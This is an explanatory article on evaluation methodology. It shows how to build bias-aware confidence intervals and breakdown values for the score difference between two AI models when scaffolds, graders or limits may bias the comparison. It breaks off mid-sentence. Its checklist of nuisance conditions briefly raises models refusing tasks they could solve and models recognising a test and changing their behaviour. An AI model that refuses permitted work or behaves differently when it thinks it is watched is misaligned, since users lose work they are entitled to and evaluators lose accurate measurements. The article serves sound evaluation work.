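# Confidence intervals for differences between AI models when the comparison may be biased by a bounded, unknown amount

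## Why an ordinary error bar can mislead when two models are compared

Researchers compare two AI models by giving them the same tasks and counting how many each one gets right. The gap between the scores depends partly on luck, since another set of tasks would have produced a somewhat different gap. Careful evaluators therefore publish a confidence interval, a range around the measured gap that accounts for luck. The usual interval accounts only for luck, but the models have often also run with different software, time limits or graders, which can shift the gap up or down by an amount that nobody knows exactly. If someone can say how large that shift could be at most, a bias-aware confidence interval accounts for both with a wider range. The method comes from econometrics, the branch of statistics that deals with economic data.

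### Scores, differences and random error

An evaluation, or eval, is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score a model's outputs. In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of tasks the model solves. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 500 programming tasks. A solves 400 (80%) and B solves 375 (75%), so the difference, A's score minus B's, is 5 percentage points.

Model A may be ahead on these 500 tasks but not on 500 others of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), written at the AI company Anthropic, treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible tasks. The 500 tasks are then used to estimate the average difference between the models over the whole pool. The estimate will be off by some amount because it depends on which tasks were drawn, and because a model may answer the same question differently on a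 second try. Statisticians call this part of the error random error, and it averages out to zero over many repetitions.

The standard error (SE) estimates the typical size of the random error. For two models on the same tasks, Miller recommends computing it from the task-by-task differences. Suppose A solved 41 tasks that B failed, B solved 16 that A failed, and they had the same result on the other 443. Each task then contributes +1, −1 or 0, and the average of these 500 numbers is 25/500, or 5.0 points. Their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the average, is about 0.33. Dividing it by the square root of 500 gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks would give 2.6 points. Pairing reduces the standard error because models tend to fail the same questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations*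 (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular evals, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

When random error follows a bell curve, about 95% of estimates land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Intervals calculated this way are usually too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred tasks, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) demonstrates. For A and B, the interval is 5.0 plus or minus 2.9, or from 2.1 to 7.9. It excludes zero, so most readers would conclude that A is the better model.

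If evaluators repeatedly drew fresh tasks and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. This long-run share is the method's coverage, and an interval labeled "95%" should have coverage of at least 95%. Error bars on published charts often fall short of that because AI developers commonly draw them one standard error long in each direction, which gives coverage of only about 68%. Arawjo (2026) criticizes this practice in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Doubling the length of the bars fixes this problem but does not account for bias in the comparison.

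### Bias and confounding

A and B ran in different scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. Perhaps A's scaffold recovered better from failed commands. If so, A solved some of the 25 extra tasks because of its scaffold, and the scaffold would help A again if the evaluators repeated the comparison on 500 new tasks.

An error that stays the same over repetitions is a bias. Here it comes from confounding, which means that a condition affecting the scores differs between the models, so its effect mixes with theirs. According to Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, this usually happens when one team measures model A in its best scaffold and another team measures model B in its own. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, Starace moved a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 points by changing only the scaffold.

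Suppose model A scores 5.0 points higher than model B on 500 shared tasks, with a standard error of 1.5. The evaluators have reason to believe that the models' different scaffolds could have shifted this difference by at most 3 points in either direction. If the scaffolds favoured A by the full 3 points, the corrected difference would be 2.0, and the ordinary interval around it would run from −0.9 to 4.9, which includes zero. If they favoured B by the full 3 points, the corrected difference would be 8.0. The evaluators cannot simply subtract the bias, because they do not know its size or direction. This comparison is the running example from here on.

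### How coverage falls

The effect of a bias on coverage depends on its size relative to the standard error. The ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. If a bias raises every estimate by one standard error, the whole interval lies above the true difference whenever random error adds more than another 0.96 standard errors. This happens about 17% of the time, so coverage falls to 83%. If the bias is two standard errors, the average estimate is already slightly too high for its interval to include the true difference, and coverage falls to 48%. This is the worst case in the running example, where the largest possible bias is exactly two standard errors.

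Nearly all of the misses also fall on the same side. If A and B were equally good and the scaffolds favoured A by 3 points, the ordinary interval would wrongly show A ahead in 52% of repetitions, compared with 2.5% without the bias.

Adding tasks to an evaluation reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks halve it. The table gives the coverage of the ordinary 95% interval for the running example and for versions of the same evaluation with more tasks.

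| Tasks | Standard error (points) | Interval: estimate plus or minus | Coverage if the bias is 1.5 points | Coverage if the bias is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.50 | 2.9 | 83% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 2.1 | 71% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 48% | 2% |
| 8,000 | 0.38 | 0.7 | 2% | under 0.1% |

If the comparison is biased by 3 points, going from 500 to 2,000 tasks lowers the estimate's typical total error (its root mean square error) from 3.4 points to 3.1. But the margin of error printed beside the estimate shrinks much more, from 2.9 points to 1.5, so a reader who trusts it is misled more than before.

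Simulations on evaluation data also show ordinary intervals missing the truth more often as the sample grows. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He had three language models grade the matches under five wordings of the instructions, and treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the truth. He then computed ordinary intervals from one grader and one wording at a time. Their coverage was reasonable at 100 matches but fell to 78% at 2,000. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that intervals for model rankings also missed more often as the number of comparisons grew, when they came from a standard ranking method that treats all graders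 as equally reliable.

Scaffolds set a similar limit. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed how reliably each of 22 agent benchmarks ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the benchmarks they examined in detail had results from only two or three scaffolds. Where the small number of scaffolds was the main source of uncertainty, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability by less than 0.1.

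The software evaluators use does not yet account for this bias. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a library that turns a table of per-task results into a statement that one model beats another, with a 95% interval and a significance test. The library is a sensible way to stop people from mistaking sampling noise for progress. Its methods account for sampling noise and the number of comparisons made, but they would not correct for a difference in scaffolds.

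### The bias-aware interval and its origins

A bias-aware interval starts with a stated bound on the bias, such as the 3 points in the running example. It is just wide enough to contain the true difference at least 95% of the time for any bias within that bound. The bound comes from an argument about the test conditions, not from the comparison itself, and the interval is only as trustworthy as that argument.

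The mathematics goes back to the statistician David Donoho. In *Statistical Estimation and Optimal Recovery* (1994), he studied how to estimate one number, such as the height of an unknown curve at a given point, from noisy and indirect measurements when we know only that the curve belongs to some limited class. He looked for the procedure with the smallest worst-case error, and found that simple procedures, which add up the measurements with fixed weights and perhaps a constant, can come within a few percent of the best procedure of any kind. That matters for intervals because the worst-case bias of a weighted sum can be calculated before anyone has seen the results. Donoho also gave an interval whose fixed length is chosen in advance to guarantee coverage over the whole class.

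*Optimal Inference in a Class of Regression Models* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2018) brought the approach into econometrics. One application was the regression discontinuity design, in which a policy applies only to people above some cutoff and the researcher estimates the jump in outcomes at that point. Few people are exactly at the cutoff, so the estimate has to use people further away, and any slope in the underlying curve biases it. The researcher does not know the slope but may be willing to assume a limit on how steep it is, which implies a largest possible bias. Armstrong and Kolesár use that maximum to build the interval, without estimating the actual bias. They also point out that adding the full bound to both ends of an ordinary interval makes it wider than necessary, because the bias cannot be both positive and negative.

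Armstrong and Kolesár also proved that for a broad range of problems, including those where the bias could equally well go either way, a method that tries to learn the bound from the data must either make the interval barely shorter or lose coverage in some of the cases it is supposed to handle. The researcher therefore has to state the bound beforehand. Their companion paper, *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models* (2018), extends the method to economic models whose equations hold only approximately. The interval there is the estimate plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier that is larger than usual to allow for the possible bias.

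Armstrong, Kolesár and Kwon (2021), in *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models*, consider regressions with many control variables, which are characteristics other than the one under study that may also affect the outcome. They assume a bound on the overall size of the controls' effects and derive the estimate that best balances worst-case bias against random error. Their setting resembles a table of evaluation results in which scaffold, computing limit and grader vary along with the model. *Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML* (2026) extends bias-aware intervals to machine-learning estimates of cause and effect, and notes that an analyst who can bound the effect of unobserved confounding may widen the interval by that amount on each side.

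As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a bias-aware interval for a difference between AI models. Using one in evaluations is a proposal, based on theory that econometricians developed for other data.

The closest related work is a study of leaderboards, the public rankings of models. A developer can privately test many variants of a model and submit only the luckiest. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants there could be before the evidence for a published lead disappears. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, which outsiders cannot observe, so Yang and Chen report a curve showing how the number changes with the correlation between variants. For example, a lead might hold up for as many as 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. The reasoning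 is similar to that behind a bias-aware interval, because Yang and Chen make an assumption about something unobservable and work out what the data then support. But their result is a number of variants, not a range for the difference between two models.

Two other recent papers address related problems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) handles unreliable graders with constrained maximum likelihood, which picks the best-fitting values within set limits. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) includes an application with scores from a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and compares its intervals with earlier ones by Armstrong and colleagues. Its method estimates how biases are distributed across many similar problems, so it requires many problems and some measurement of the bias in each, whereas the evaluators of A and B have only one comparison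 and a bound on its bias.

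## Stating which difference is being estimated and what could bias it

The first step towards a bias-aware interval is to write the comparison as an equation with a term for everything that could have moved the scores. For one model's attempt at one task, it reads:

score = task effect + β × (1 for model A, 0 for model B) + γ₁ × z₁ + γ₂ × z₂ + … + error

The running example has 1,000 such equations, one for each model on each of the 500 tasks. The score is 100 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one, so averages are in percentage points. The task effect measures how easy the task is for both models. β (beta) is the difference between the models that the evaluators want to know. Each z records a nuisance condition, a feature of the test that affects scores but is not part of the intended comparison. Here z₁ could be 1 for a run in scaffold S, which model A used, and 0 for a run in scaffold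 T, which model B used. Its effect γ₁ (gamma) is then how many points S adds compared with T. Other z's could record the time limit or the grader. The error includes the luck of the individual run and any tendency of a model to do unusually well or badly on a particular task, and it averages to zero over the whole pool of tasks.

Armstrong and colleagues use the same form and divide the control variables into two groups. The analyst sets a limit on the size of the effects in one group but not in the other. In a model comparison, the nuisance conditions belong in the limited group and the task effects in the unlimited one. The task effects need no limit because pairing removes them.

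### The paired difference

Subtracting model B's equation for a task from model A's gives:

difference on the task = β + γ₁ × (z₁ for A − z₁ for B) + … + (A's error − B's error)

The task effect cancels out. Averaging over all tasks shrinks the errors towards zero but does not change the γ terms, whose sum is the bias. If A ran in S and B in T, the scaffold adds γ₁ to the bias. A condition that was the same for both models adds nothing. For example, a strict time limit that lowers each model's score by 4 points does not change the difference.

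Call the task-by-task differences D₁ to Dₙ and their average D̄. The variance of the differences is the sum of (Dᵢ − D̄)² divided by n − 1, and an average of n independent values has one nth of that variance, so:

SE = √( Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Miller also gives a version that needs only each model's own standard error and the correlation between their scores:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation

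In the running example, both models solved 359 tasks and neither solved 84, which gives a correlation of 0.68. The formula gives 3.20 + 3.75 − 4.72 = 2.23, so the standard error is 1.5 points, as before. Someone who has only the two published averages does not know the correlation and has to use the larger standard error of 2.6 points. Tasks that come in related groups need a further correction, which is part of estimating the error variance.

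The standard error is almost no help in detecting a bias. Suppose that scaffold S let A pass 15 tasks it would otherwise have failed, and that B failed all 15. Those 15 passes would raise A's lead from 2.0 points to 5.0, but the standard error only from 1.3 to 1.5.

A scaffold can also help on some tasks and hurt on others. In a pooled analysis of nine agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated an 84% probability that these task-specific effects vary more between scaffolds than between models. These gains and losses partly cancel in the average, and only the net effect counts as bias.

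### These tasks, or the tasks they stand for

The equation does not define β, so evaluators have to choose an estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. Part of that choice concerns the tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) known as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the evaluation, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the whole pool of similar questions.

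The choice affects the standard error. For benchmark accuracy, the tasks are fixed and the only randomness is in how a model answers on a given run. Suppose repeated runs showed that this accounts for half the variance in the running example. The standard error for the difference would then be 1.1 points on these 500 tasks, against 1.5 over the whole pool. If the lead were 2.5 points instead of 5.0, the interval for these tasks would run from 0.4 to 4.6, which excludes zero, and the interval for the pool would run from −0.4 to 5.4, which includes it. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, some pairs of the 22 models the agency tested may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

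The choice also affects which conditions count as biases. If model A's training data contained some of the questions and answers, its benchmark accuracy is still correct, because A does solve those tasks, but the score overstates how well A would do on similar questions it has never seen. Exposure to the test is therefore a nuisance condition only for generalized accuracy, whereas a helpful scaffold can bias both. Claims about what a model can do nearly always cover more than the particular tasks tested, so the running example concerns generalized accuracy.

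### Which protocol the difference refers to

The choice also involves the protocol, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation, from the choice of tasks and the wording of prompts to the scoring. The Network wants grading to be the same for every model. But it lets evaluators either keep the conditions under which models produce their answers the same, or adapt them to each model to find out what each is capable of.

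These are different estimands, and the same results can give a different answer for each. Starace ran every model in three scaffolds on GAIA. The ReAct scaffold alternates between reasoning and action, planner-actor-rater divides the work among three roles, and planner-then-executor writes a full plan before using any tools. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 86 harder tasks, with three attempts at each, excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

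| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 74.0 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 76.9 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 82.2 |

Opus leads with the planner-actor-rater scaffold, Gemini leads when each model has its best scaffold, and GPT-5.5 leads on average. Opus minus Gemini is −13.6, 8.5 or −3.6 points depending on the shared scaffold, −2.9 on average, and −2.3 with each at its best. There are so few tasks that each score has a 95% interval of about 7 or 8 points either way, so many of these leads could be luck. ReAct also came with somewhat different tools. But even with a million tasks, the five differences could still disagree, because they measure different things.

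Someone who will use both models in one scaffold needs the difference in that scaffold, but someone who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous usually needs its best performance, since a determined user would look for a good setup. The best of three measured scores tends to overstate that performance, because it is partly the result of luck. The Network therefore advises evaluators to tune the protocol on one set of tasks and report results from another, and suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning as a starting point.

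When a company is choosing between two finished products, each with its own scaffold, the scaffolds' contribution is part of the difference the company wants to know, so there is no scaffold bias to correct. Existing leaderboards also support this comparison best. On the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete systems, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

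### Additive effects and interactions

The equation so far assumes that a nuisance condition adds the same number of points to either model's score, which makes its effect additive. If scaffold S helps A more than it helps B, the scaffold and the model interact, and the equation needs another term:

δ × (1 for model A, 0 for model B) × z₁

Here δ (delta) is how much more S helps A than B, and β is now the difference between the models in scaffold T, where z₁ is 0. If both models run in S, subtracting their equations removes γ₁ as before but leaves β + δ, which is the difference in S. If evaluators want the average of the differences in S and T instead, the right answer is β + δ/2, so the comparison in S has a bias of δ/2 even though both models ran under identical conditions.

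In Starace's results, switching from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor, which had the same tools, lowered Opus's score by 1.3 points and raised Gemini's by 10.8. Testing both models in only one of these scaffolds would therefore give a difference between them that is about 6 points away from the average difference over the two. Across all five models in the experiment, Starace's test rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect every model equally (p < 0.0001).

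A shared protocol can hide a difference completely. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data source. The shared scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and the grader checked the form of the submission, not whether the records were right. Two leading models both scored 97.5, and a script with no AI model in it scored 96.8. When the models had to handle those steps themselves and the grader compared the records with the truth, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.97 out of 1. Changing only the scaffold or only the grader was not enough to reveal these differences. The original tie was correct for the original protocol but a very poor guide to how the models would compare under other protocols.

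Analysts should expect some interaction whenever two models have quite different scores, because there is less room for improvement near 100%. Statisticians often work with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points, but raises another's from 90% to only 96%, a gain of 6 points. The effects are equal in log-odds but differ by 17 percentage points. An analyst who states a bound in percentage points should therefore not assume that a scaffold has the same effect on a strong model as on a weak one.

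Interactions need no new method. Armstrong and colleagues show how to add them to the regression as further control variables, centred so that β becomes a weighted average of the differences under each condition. The analyst chooses the weights. Putting all the weight on one scaffold gives the difference with that scaffold, and equal weights give the plain average.

The difference between the models at their best does not fit this scheme, because the best scaffold may differ between them. Each model's shortfall is the number of points by which its score under the protocol falls below its best score. The bias is B's shortfall minus A's. If A's developers tuned the scaffold for A and ran B with default settings, the bias probably favours A. If each shortfall is between 0 and 3 points, the bias is between −3 and 3 points.

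### Three ways to arrange the comparison

How much evaluators can learn about a bias from the data depends on which models they ran under which protocols. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept two ways to compare models on long agent tasks. Evaluators can either give every model the same harness (scaffold) or vary the harness systematically.

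When the models share one protocol, its additive effects cancel, and only interactions between the protocol and the models can bias the estimated difference. If the evaluators want only the difference under that protocol, the protocol introduces no bias. How far the result carries over to other scaffolds depends on the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues measured how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research.

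Using the same code does not guarantee the same conditions. In Starace's experiment, Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the published software could not read, so the fault affected only Anthropic's models. Counting the affected attempts as failures lowers Opus's score in planner-actor-rater from 83.7 to 69.8, a nuisance effect of about 14 points in a comparison meant to vary only the model and the scaffold.

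Running every model under every protocol takes more runs but lets evaluators estimate the interactions. With two models and two scaffolds there are four average scores, and the interaction is A's lead in S minus A's lead in T. The evaluators can then report the difference in either scaffold or any weighted average of the two. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used this design for safety tests, with the same questions throughout, across six models, four configurations and four benchmarks. Splitting the data this way leaves less for each combination of model, configuration and benchmark. In that study, a test on a single combination had an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if the drop was about 5.8 points or more. A claim about scaffolds in general also still needs an assumption about the ones that weren't tested.

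In the running example, A always ran in scaffold S and B always ran in T, so the indicators for model A and scaffold S are the same column of ones and zeros. As a result, β and γ₁ appear in the data only as a sum, which is 5.0. The table shows four possibilities for the two unmeasured scores. In all four, the observed scores are the same: 80 for A in S and 75 for B in T.

| Possibility | A in T | B in S | A − B in S | A − B in T | Each at its best |
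|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S adds 3 points to both models | 77 | 78 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The scaffold makes no difference | 80 | 75 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| T adds 3 points to both models | 83 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Each model does better in its own scaffold | 78 | 74 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The 1,000 results are equally consistent with every row. In these rows, the scaffold's effect is limited to 3 points in either direction. Without such a limit, A's score in T could be anything from 0 to 100, so its lead over B in T could be anything from −75 to 25. A long regression, which includes every nuisance condition and puts no limit on their effects, has no unique solution here. The evaluators have only the plain difference of 5.0 and whatever they can establish about the scaffolds from other evidence.

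Many leaderboards fall between these arrangements. The data that Hardy and colleagues analysed for USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, cover 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 of the 26 possible model-scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. Suppose that in the running example a third model, C, also ran in both scaffolds and scored 70 in S and 67 in T. Subtracting 3 points from A's lead would remove the bias, provided that S helps A or B exactly as much as it helps C. If no model or scaffold links two parts of a leaderboard, a statistical model with prior assumptions will still produce an estimate of the gap between them, but Hardy and colleagues point out that those assumptions cannot replace the missing evidence.

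### Questions for finding the nuisance conditions

The following questions help identify the z's in a comparison. They draw on the problems described above and on the settings that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document. The bias bound needs to account for any condition that differed between the models, but for a shared condition only if it could affect the models differently and the claim goes beyond the protocol.

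- What is the claim about: these tasks or similar ones, a model or a complete system, one protocol or each model at its best?
- Did both models attempt the same tasks, and did the evaluators treat crashed or missing attempts in the same way?
- Did the intended model answer every time? The team behind *Safety Under Scaffolding* had to discard 2,000 records because a different version of Gemini had produced them.
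- Which decisions did the scaffold make? It may choose what the model sees, which tools it has, when to retry, what to drop from a long history and when to stop.
- Who wrote and tuned the prompts, for which model, and on which tasks?
- Did the models have the same limits on time, text length, reasoning effort and number of attempts? Could the same limit have hurt one of them more?
- Which company's servers ran each model, and did they shorten its context or store its numbers at lower precision to save money?
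- Were safeguards switched on, and did either model refuse tasks that it could have solved?
- Did the same grader apply the same criteria to both models? If the grader was itself a language model, did anyone check its verdicts against human ones for each model separately?
- Could either model have seen the answers, in its training data, on the internet during the test or in files left in the test environment?
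- Did either model show signs of recognizing that it was in a test, and could that have changed its behaviour?

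## Computing the interval from one difference and one bound

A bias-aware interval for two models needs the measured difference, its standard error (SE) and the bias bound B, which is the largest bias the evaluators allow for in either direction. In the running example these are 5.0, 1.5 and 3 points. For now, take the bound and the standard error as given. The interval is then

estimate ± cv(B/SE) × SE

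where cv is a critical value that takes the place of the usual 1.96 and grows with the bound.

### Where the critical value comes from

Dividing the error in the estimate by the standard error splits it into two parts:

(estimate − true difference) / SE = bias / SE + random error / SE

The last term follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Without bias, it falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of repetitions, which gives the ordinary interval. A bias moves the centre of the curve from 0 to bias/SE. The evaluators do not know where the centre is, but because the bias is at most B in either direction, the centre is within t = B/SE of 0. They need a c large enough that at least 95% of the curve lies between −c and c, wherever in that range the centre is.

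It is enough to check the largest allowed bias. If the centre is at b, the share of the curve between −c and c is

Φ(c − b) − Φ(−c − b)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose b is positive and increases slightly. Some of the curve moves out past c and some moves in past −c, but more moves out, because the curve is higher at the limit closer to its centre. The share therefore falls as the bias grows, and a c that works for the largest bias works for every smaller one. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* states this result in a 2019 proposition.

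The critical value cv(t) is the c that gives exactly 95% when b = t, which is the 95% quantile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and variance 1. In R, `sqrt(qchisq(0.95, 1, t^2))` computes it. The table applies critical values from *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) to the running example. All columns except the second and third are in percentage points.

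| B | t = B/SE | cv(t) | Half-width, cv(t) × SE | Interval | Cruder half-width, B + 1.96 × SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.960 | 2.9 | 2.1 to 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.181 | 3.3 | 1.7 to 8.3 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.646 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 9.0 | 4.4 |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | 3.145 | 4.7 | 0.3 to 9.7 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.645 | 5.5 | −0.5 to 10.5 | 5.9 |

Once B is at least as large as the standard error, cv(t) is almost exactly t + 1.645, so the half-width is almost exactly B + 1.645 × SE. The ordinary interval uses 1.96 because it has to allow for misses on both sides, 2.5% on each. If a bias of one standard error favours A, the interval almost never lies entirely below the true difference. Random error would first have to cancel the bias and then push the estimate far in the other direction, which happens about once in 7,500 repetitions. Nearly all of the permitted 5% of misses are therefore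 on one side, and a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 in 5% of cases. For a 90% interval the corresponding number is 1.282, and for a 99% interval it is 2.326. (A note under Armstrong and Kolesár's table gives the two-sided quantile instead, 1.96 for a 95% interval, but the values in the table match 1.645.)

The last column shows the result of extending the ordinary interval by B at each end. This interval is also valid, but it is longer than necessary, since its coverage never drops below about 97.5% once B is at least as large as the standard error. With a bound of 3 points, the excess length is about 9%. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) compares its own method with a similar interval, whose length is twice the worst-case bias plus an allowance for noise. The bias in that paper comes from approximating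 the target with a weighted sum of statistics, not from differences in test conditions.

### What the guarantee covers

Econometricians call an interval honest if it keeps its coverage across every case the analyst allows for. Noack and Rothe (2024), in *Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs*, contrast this with a weaker guarantee that coverage becomes correct in each individual case as the data grow. Under the weaker guarantee, coverage could still be poor in some cases at any given sample size, and the analyst does not know which case is real.

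The interval is too cautious when the bias is small. With B = 3 in the running example, coverage is 95% if the bias is 3 points, 99.6% if it is 1.5 points and 99.97% if there is none. A cleverer method could not shorten the interval much. For a given design with normal errors of known variance, Armstrong and colleagues show that any other 95% interval with the same guarantee must be at least 71.7% as long on average as the best interval of this type, even when the nuisance conditions have no effect.

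Armstrong and Kolesár's 2016 paper shows how much a small bound can matter for a borderline result. They reanalysed a study of Head Start, a US programme for young children from poor families. In 1965 the government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for funding, and the study compared child mortality in counties on either side of that cutoff. One estimate was 1.11 fewer deaths per 100,000 children, with a standard error of 0.52. The limit on curvature that would justify this estimate implies a worst-case bias of only about 0.4 standard errors, which gives a critical value of 2.107. The interval for the change in deaths then runs from −2.2 to −0.01 and barely excludes zero. Armstrong and Kolesár consider that limit very optimistic. With a more cautious limit and the estimate suited to it, the interval runs from −6.4 to 0.01.

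The critical value most often quoted from their paper is 2.18, which corresponds to a bias bound of half a standard error. It applies to a common type of problem in which the researcher can trade bias against random error by choosing how much data to use from far from the point of interest. The evaluators of A and B can't make that trade, and their bound is two standard errors, so they need a critical value of 3.65.

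### The breakdown value

With a bound of 3 points, the interval for A's lead runs from −0.5 to 10.5 and includes zero. A reader who thinks the scaffolds could have shifted the result by only 2 points would get 0.5 to 9.5 and conclude that A is better. The breakdown value tells both readers where the conclusion changes. It is the largest bound at which a conclusion still holds, here that A is better than B. To find it, set the lower end of the interval to zero and solve for B:

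cv(B/SE) = estimate / SE

In the running example the right-hand side is 5.0/1.5 = 3.33. Since cv(t) is about t + 1.645 in this range, B/SE is 1.69 and the breakdown value is about 2.5 points. The shortcut is

breakdown value ≈ estimate − 1.645 × SE

The shortcut is accurate when the estimate is at least 2.65 standard errors, or about 4 points in this example. Below that, it gives too large a bound. For a lead of 3.0 points with the same standard error, the shortcut gives 0.5 points, but the exact bound is 0.3. If the ordinary interval already includes zero, no bound supports the conclusion, whatever the shortcut gives.

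The breakdown value shows how large the bias would need to be if A were no better than B. Bias and chance would then have to explain A's whole lead, and the data imply with 95% confidence that the bias would be at least 2.5 points. The breakdown value does not estimate the actual bias.

Each conclusion has its own breakdown value. The claim that A leads by at least 1 point holds only for bounds up to about 1.5 points. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reporting the breakdown value next to an interval based on a carefully chosen bound. Armstrong and Kolesár also suggest plotting the interval against the bound so that readers can find the interval for the bound they choose.

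Many published leads have no breakdown value. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. Only three passed an ordinary significance test, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Random error alone could explain the other 391 leads, so arguing about scaffolds would be pointless for them. The top-ranked model in the first version of the leaderboard led by 2.61 standard errors, which by the calculation above would remain significant with a bias of up to 0.96 standard errors.

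### What more tasks can achieve

If the measured difference stayed at 5.0 points, the ordinary interval would exclude zero with about 170 tasks. The bias-aware interval with B = 3 would need roughly 760, because 1.645 standard errors must be less than the 2 points left after subtracting B from the difference. With 8,000 tasks, the bias-aware interval would run from 1.4 to 8.6. Adding more tasks could not make it narrower than 2 to 8, because that doesn't reduce B.

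The half-width is always greater than B, so if the measured difference is B or less, the interval includes zero however many tasks the evaluators use. If A led by 2.5 points in the running example, a larger evaluation could not establish that A is better unless the measured lead grew. Otherwise, the evaluators would need a smaller bound, either from better evidence about the scaffolds or from a comparison in which the scaffolds differ less.

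Planning a new evaluation is harder, because the evaluators do not know what difference they will measure. Suppose A is truly 5 points better, but the scaffolds favour B by 3 points, the full bound. As the number of tasks grows, the measured difference will settle near 2 points, and the interval will keep including zero. Evaluators can be sure that enough tasks will reveal a true lead only if it is more than twice the bound, or 6 points here. Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, calls the range of true differences within twice the bound of zero the dead zone, and recommends reporting its half-width with every bias-aware interval.

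Outside the dead zone, Freeman gives the number of tasks needed to detect a true difference Δ even if the bias takes its worst value. For an 80% chance of excluding zero, the formula is

number of tasks ≈ ( (1.645 + 0.84) × s / (Δ − 2B) )²

where s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, 33.4 points in the running example. With B = 3, a true lead of 10 points requires about 430 tasks, a lead of 8 points about 1,700, and a lead of 7 points about 6,900. If the evaluators knew that there was no bias, the same formula with B = 0 would require only about 110 tasks for the 8-point lead.

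Choosing a different honest interval would not avoid this loss. Freeman proves that every honest method has the same dead zone when a shift in the bias can exactly imitate a shift in the true difference, as it can when each model ran only in its own scaffold. The dead zone remains even if the bias is zero, because that cannot be determined from the data.

### Biases that can run in only one direction

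Evaluators sometimes know which model the conditions favoured. Suppose A's developers wrote scaffold S, so that the scaffolds added somewhere between 0 and 3 points to A's lead. Subtracting the midpoint of that range, 1.5 points, from the estimate leaves 3.5, and the remaining bias is at most 1.5 points in either direction. The critical value for t = 1 is 2.646, so the interval is 3.5 plus or minus 4.0, or from −0.5 to 7.5.

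More generally, if the bias in A's favour is between L and U, where negative numbers mean that it favours B, the interval is

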